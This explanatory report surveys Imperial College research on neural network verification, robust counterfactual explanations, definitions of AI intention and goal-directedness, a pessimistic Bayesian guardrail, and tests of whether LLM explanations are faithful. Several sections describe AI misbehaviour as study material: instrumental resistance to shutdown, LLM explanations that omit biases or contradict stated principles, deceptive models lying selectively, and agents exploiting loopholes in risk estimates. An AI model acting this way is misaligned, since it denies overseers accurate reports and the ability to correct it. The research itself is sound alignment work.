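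The group has come closest to real use in aviation. In a talk advertised by I-X, Lomuscio described work with Boeing on detecting runways and estimating an aircraft's distance from the centreline. The group has also recently turned to models that combine images with text, and its interests now include "physical AI", such as vision-language-action models that control robots. Lomuscio lists these as current themes, but the group doesn't yet seem to have published a proof about such a model.

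Work from elsewhere suggests what a proof might look like. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use models that turn images and phrases into points in the same space and label each image with the nearest phrase. A pair of phrases defines a direction in that space, such as "more triangular", and the method calculates exactly how far an image's point can move in that direction before the label changes. A picture of gyoza kept its label up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, after which the label changed to samosa. This exactness applies only to points in the model's internal space. The researchers assume that moving a point corresponds to making a real dumpling more triangular, and they support that assumption with experiments.

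Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can verify that vision-language-action models perform physical reasoning, despite their rising scores on robot benchmarks.

### Explanations that survive retraining

Leofante is the main link between this work and the Centre for Explainable AI. Besides the two papers that he and Lomuscio have on the CDT's list, REAL Lab lists two more from 2023 on robust explanations, one of them with formal verification in its title. In 2025 Leofante, Lomuscio and M. Stoica used counterfactuals to detect inputs unlike a network's training data. Verification and explanation are therefore more closely connected than the CDT's list suggests. Lomuscio's lab shouldn't get all the credit for this connection, because Leofante was already publishing on neural network verification with other researchers in 2018.

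Leofante's work at the centre concerns counterfactual explanations, which can become invalid when a model is retrained. For example, a bank may tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant reapplies with that income, it may reject them again. Earlier methods tried to prevent this by testing the advice on a handful of retrained models.

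Jiang, Leofante, Rago and Toni (2023), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, replaced the tests with a proof. They let every weight in the network move by up to a chosen amount, δ (not the δ in the ReLU encoding), and call a counterfactual Δ-robust if it gets the desired decision from every network in that range. This reverses local robustness, which varies the input and keeps the network fixed.

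For example, a lender might use a simple linear model that approves anyone for whom income − debt − 0.2 is positive, with income and debt measured in units of £100,000. An applicant who earns £50,000 and owes £40,000 scores −0.1 and is refused. An income of £62,000 would raise the score to 0.02, so an ordinary counterfactual might suggest that figure. But retraining might change the weights on income and debt (both 1) and the constant 0.2 by up to 0.05 each. In the worst case, the new score is 0.95 × 0.62 − 1.05 × 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.081, and the lender refuses again. With an income of £71,000, which is £9,000 higher, the worst-case score is just above zero, so the applicant would be approved after any retraining within those limits.

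The check replaces each weight in a neural network with a range and uses a mixed-integer programme to find the worst output. Jiang and colleagues examined several existing methods of generating counterfactuals and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They then built the check into the search for counterfactuals, to find one that passes. The longer journal version, *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes and compares eleven ways of generating counterfactuals.

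The guarantee covers only weight changes up to δ. Retraining from scratch can exceed that limit even when the new network behaves much like the old one. A larger δ covers more of these cases but requires more of the applicant. The advice can also be safe but unrealistic. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) addresses this by keeping counterfactuals close to real data. Jianglin Lan, one of its authors, had earlier written verification papers with Lomuscio, so Leofante isn't the only link.

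The most direct recent follow-up gives up certainty for speed. Marzari, Leofante and two colleagues showed in 2024 that checking robustness to model changes exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. Their alternative, published in fuller form in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, samples possible changes and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. RobustX, a 2025 software library from Leofante and others, lets researchers generate and compare robust counterfactuals.

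Proof can also produce an explanation directly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods for finding a small set of input features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. If income and debt alone are enough to determine a loan refusal, the lender can tell the applicant so with certainty, and the applicant knows that disputing anything else is pointless. Most popular methods that rank inputs by importance offer no such guarantee.

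### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a network is robust around 50 photographs doesn't guarantee anything about the next photograph a camera takes. A robust network can also be wrong, since a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. Similarly, a lender could prove that its counterfactuals will remain valid after retraining even if its lending rule is discriminatory.

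Scale is still a barrier. Large language models have billions of weights, compared with 21.8 million in the largest network that Kouvaros and colleagues tested, and they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The deeper problem for alignment is that nobody knows what the verifier should prove. A verifier can check that the score for "stop sign" stays highest because that is a condition on numbers. Nobody has written such a condition for honesty. It would have to specify which sentences are true and which parts of the network amount to the model's beliefs. Researchers have defined deception for simple causal models of agents, but those definitions don't give a verifier anything to check in the weights of a chatbot.

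People who want formal guarantees for advanced AI reply that nobody needs to verify the AI system itself. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out this case for a programme at ARIA, a UK research funding agency. AI agents would write software, hardware designs and control systems together with proofs that these meet their specifications, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. Even when a proof is very hard to find, checking it is much easier, so the AI that found it needn't be trustworthy. Ammann concedes that a conventional proof may not be feasible when the product itself contains a neural network, such as a controller for a power grid. In such cases, the programme hopes to train a second network as a certificate, a mathematical object whose validity implies that the controller is safe.

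This is a good answer for products whose safe behaviour engineers can describe, such as a grid that must stay stable. It doesn't require a definition of honesty, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the system that wrote it is honest. It doesn't help much with an AI system that gives advice or negotiates, because the output itself is in doubt and has no specification. The original 2024 plan aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

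Ammann also accepts that as machines take over the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme therefore funds tools that show people hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. An engineer who approves a specification without understanding it could get a valid proof of the wrong property, so formal guarantees for more powerful systems are likely to need better explanations as well as faster verifiers.

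## What has this research contributed to AI alignment?

Researchers at Imperial have mostly contributed precise definitions and measurements of things that people in alignment often discuss loosely, such as whether an AI system intends an outcome or explains itself faithfully. The definitions work well on small examples but are hard to apply to LLMs. The tests of explanations work on LLMs, though they catch only some kinds of false explanation.

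### What it means for an AI system to intend something

The most direct link between Toni's group and alignment is Francis Rhys Ward's work on deception and goals, which also involved Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* raised a question about intention, because passing on a falsehood by mistake isn't deception. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can intend anything. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that people can test by watching what a system does.

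An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew that he would destroy the car but didn't intend to, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

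The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it would skip any of these steps if they were sure to happen without it. Alignment researchers call such steps instrumental goals, and worry about them because systems with very different final goals could all have a reason to avoid being switched off. But the definition leaves out harm that a system foresees and doesn't care about, so a system could be very dangerous without intending any harm.

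An agent may also have several reasons that are only sufficient together, or may affect an outcome only in some circumstances. The full definition therefore compares whole policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. If the agent follows policy π and its total payoff is U, it intends a set of outcomes when there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π]

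and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances is enough. E stands for the expected value.

Suppose a video app earns 1 point when a user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users like only comedy and half like only drama, but all of them watch addictive videos. Showing everyone addictive videos earns 1 point per user, while showing everyone comedy earns 0.5. If the drama fans were certain to watch whatever came on, showing comedy would also earn 1. The app therefore intends to make drama fans watch when it shows addictive videos, and the same argument works for comedy fans. Some users may fall asleep with the app running, which also earns a point. The app doesn't intend that, because it would get the point whichever videos it showed.

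Nobody can read an AI system's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is fixed. They proved that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

The best example of the behavioural version comes from CoinRun, a video game. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

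Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept giving them if the user said "apple" instead.

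The test failed in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm. This is a serious problem for using the test on LLMs. Researchers can move a coin in a game without changing anything else, but any sentence they add to a prompt may change how the model interprets the whole conversation.

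### How strongly a system pursues a goal

Matt MacDermott, another CDT student and a co-author of the intention paper, worked with James Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt on a related paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in saying a system has a goal when this helps them predict its behaviour. The paper proposes a way to quantify how much assuming a goal improves these predictions.

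To calculate it, researchers choose a possible goal and imagine agents that pursue that goal at every level of skill but otherwise act as randomly as possible. They find the imagined agent that best predicts the real system's choices, then subtract the score for random guessing from that agent's score.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese with probability p, its goal-directedness is

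ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, which explains the last row. The measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. It doesn't change if researchers double all the payoffs, and it is zero for any goal that the system can't affect.

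MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The measure depends heavily on which goals people think to check. A system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring an LLM against its own text would reveal little. The measure can also fail to distinguish two goals that coincide in the test environment. In CoinRun's ordinary levels, the coin is at the end, so an agent that runs to the end would also appear to be strongly pursuing the coin. The intention test separates the two goals by moving the coin. MacDermott and colleagues accept that interventions like this might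 distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but leave that to later work. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but much harder for an AI agent working in a company.

### A guardrail that listens to pessimists

MacDermott also worked with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on a way to block an AI agent's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of competing theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' risk estimates may hide a disaster that the correct theory predicts, so it is safer to use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

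"Bayesian" means that each theory has a probability, which rises or falls as data come in. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
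| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probability-weighted average risk is 0.157, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.2 would allow the action. With α at 0.15, theories A and B are plausible and the highest risk is 0.3, so the guardrail blocks it. Lowering α to 0.05 adds theory C and raises the estimate to 0.9, while raising α to 0.5 leaves only A and lowers the estimate to 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates the risk is at most δ. This requires the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers.

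They tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. The test started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept the agent safe but earned very little. With middling values of α, it did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious method has a guarantee that averaging lacks, but the experiment doesn't show that it is more useful in practice.

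This guardrail needs data about what counts as harm, rather than the exact safety condition that engineers must write for the verifiers Lomuscio's group builds. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to get those data. They also list problems such as calculating the probabilities for realistic theories and stopping an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network's risk estimate.

The STAI CDT lists the paper among its students' publications, but the paper isn't really an Imperial project. MacDermott is the only one of the seven authors with an Imperial affiliation, and also gives affiliations with Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, and LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. The paper is better evidence that the CDT has trained people who go on to work on alignment.

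### Testing whether an LLM's explanation is faithful

People could find out a system's reasons more easily by asking it, if its answers were faithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) devised a test of whether such answers are faithful in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. One of them, Oana-Maria Camburu, was at University College London at the time but is now an assistant professor at Imperial and appears on the centre's membership list.

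The test adds a word to a question and checks how far the model's answer shifts and whether its explanation mentions the word. In one example, the researchers gave Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage and asked whether the horses were scrawny. The model gave "can't tell" a 75% probability. When the researchers added the word "joyous" to describe the horses, that fell to 5%, and the probability of "no" rose from 24% to 94%. The model's explanation, that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, mentioned the word that had changed its answer, as a faithful explanation should.

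An older test counted only how often explanations left out words that had changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between how much a word affected the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 0 means that the two are uncorrelated. The table gives the results for the largest Llama 2 model when it explained its answers after giving them.

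| Task | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The model's explanations for the common-sense questions scored best on the old test and worst on the new one. They tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned the important words along with many unimportant ones.

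A year later, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) became the first paper from this line of work to list Camburu at Imperial. The researchers tested 75 models and found that larger, more capable ones gave more faithful explanations, though even good models sometimes failed. When "the building" was changed to "the greyish building", a 72-billion-parameter model switched from answering that it couldn't tell whether a man was outdoors (99.8% confidence) to answering that he was (94%), but its explanation didn't mention "greyish". The researchers also found that the correlation depends on how wordy the explanations are and how often the added words matter, so they proposed a second measure that accounts for both.

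Camburu's more recent work uses the test to train models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues first taught two small LLMs to predict whether an added phrase had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but they still didn't mention the phrase in their explanations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for mentioning phrases that had mattered and leaving out those that hadn't. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions that the models hadn't trained on.

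The improvement carried over less well to other kinds of influence. Training on random words helped one of the two models a little when the added phrase was a user's opinion, but didn't help the other. Training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. The models seem to have learned to disclose one kind of influence rather than to be open about their reasons in general.

Camburu also started the project behind *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which appears to be the work that Siegel and colleagues summarise in their 2025 paper. The 2026 paper covered hiring, loans and university admissions, and found that eight leading LLMs had biases that their explanations left out. Some were based on familiar traits, such as gender and race, and others on less expected ones, such as whether an applicant spoke Spanish. These tests are more realistic than adding "joyous" to a sentence, and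 closer to the decisions that Toni's group wants people to be able to contest.

### Could an explanation expose a model that misreports its reasons?

Toni and Camburu study explanations meant for people who use a system. Interpretability research, in the sense common in alignment, studies a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. People use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, but the difference matters because a model writes its own explanations and could write false ones.

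*From Plausible to Actionable* gives a strong argument against relying on LLMs' explanations of their own answers. An LLM has no access to information about how it reached its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to reflect introspection. Even if an LLM had that information, it could hide it, and a user who saw only the explanation couldn't tell.

The best reply is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which isn't Imperial work but shares an author, Noah Siegel, with Camburu's papers. It tested 18 LLMs on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other LLMs then tried to predict each model's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer,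 even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that LLMs have some information about their own reasoning that an outsider doesn't.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

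This reply answers the claim that LLMs know nothing about their own reasons, but it doesn't show that people can trust a deceptive model. Such a model could explain its answers to ordinary medical questions honestly and lie only where it mattered. Tests that change the input offer some protection because they compare the explanation with what the model does. These tests revealed that GPT-5.2 contradicted its stated principle, but they work only if researchers think to change the factor the model is hiding.

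Looking inside the model could help here, and MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that it may eventually reveal goals that behaviour doesn't. But it isn't a complete answer either. Siegel and colleagues point to a method that used a model's internal activity to detect when it gave an answer it "knew" was false. Later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues think reliable checks may need tests of both behaviour and internal activity, which seems right, because one may catch a lie that the other misses.

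### Do AI laboratories use this work?

AI companies have helped produce this research. Everitt, Siegel and Nicolas Heess listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation on these papers, and the company publicly hosts the code for the 2025 faithfulness tests. OpenAI supported Camburu's work on *Biases in the Blind Spot* with a grant from its programme on aligning very capable AI.

There is much less evidence that anyone uses the results to decide whether a model is safe. None of these papers reports that its methods have been adopted by an AI company or by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. This is only weak evidence that they haven't been, because companies don't publish all their tests and papers come out before anyone has had time to adopt their methods. But Anthropic wrote in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*,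 that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The first version of Camburu and Siegel's test had been public for more than a year by then, so Anthropic either didn't know of it or didn't think it was good enough for its models.
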